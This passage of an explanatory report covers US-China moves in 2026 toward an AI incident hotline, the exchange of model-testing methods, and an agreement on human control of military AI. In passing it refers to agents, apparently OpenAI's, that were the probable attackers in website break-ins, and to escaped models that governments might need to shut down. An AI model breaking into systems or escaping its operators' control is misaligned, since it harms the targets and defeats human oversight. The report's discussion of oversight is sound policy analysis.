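The US and Chinese governments took a first step towards handling such a case in September 2026, when they agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and China refers to AI. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

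The White House did not say when the agreed channel would start, which incidents it would cover, or what information the two sides would share, the Greek technology site InfoCom reports. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist cited by VOA, thinks that an agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use it. He says each government first needs a domestic system that requires AI companies to report serious incidents. The two sides would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other.

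The incidents of 2026 show why companies' reporting matters. If OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents as the probable attackers, the US government could hardly have warned Beijing on the first day. A government that reports an escaped model also admits that it lost control and may reveal what the model can do. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

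In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. On 19 November, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

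Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says the agreement was not in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how it would check that the other was complying, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

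The competition over chips continued throughout. The American rule on remote access took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and two Chinese ministries opposed it. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that China's official account of the meeting didn't mention chip controls. McGuire, a former National Security Council official cited above on Chinese chips, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Trump has also said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI.

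The two governments are most likely to cooperate against a system that threatens both countries and that neither wants to keep, such as one used by hackers or terrorists, or an escaped model with no protector. They are less likely to cooperate against a powerful military model, because its owner would see a request to switch it off as an attempt to weaken the country's defences. Inspections could help distinguish the two cases, but they would let each side see inside the other's most secret data centres.

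Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They could settle the details of the incident channel there, but its announced purpose is communication, and neither government has publicly promised to shut down a data centre at the other's request.
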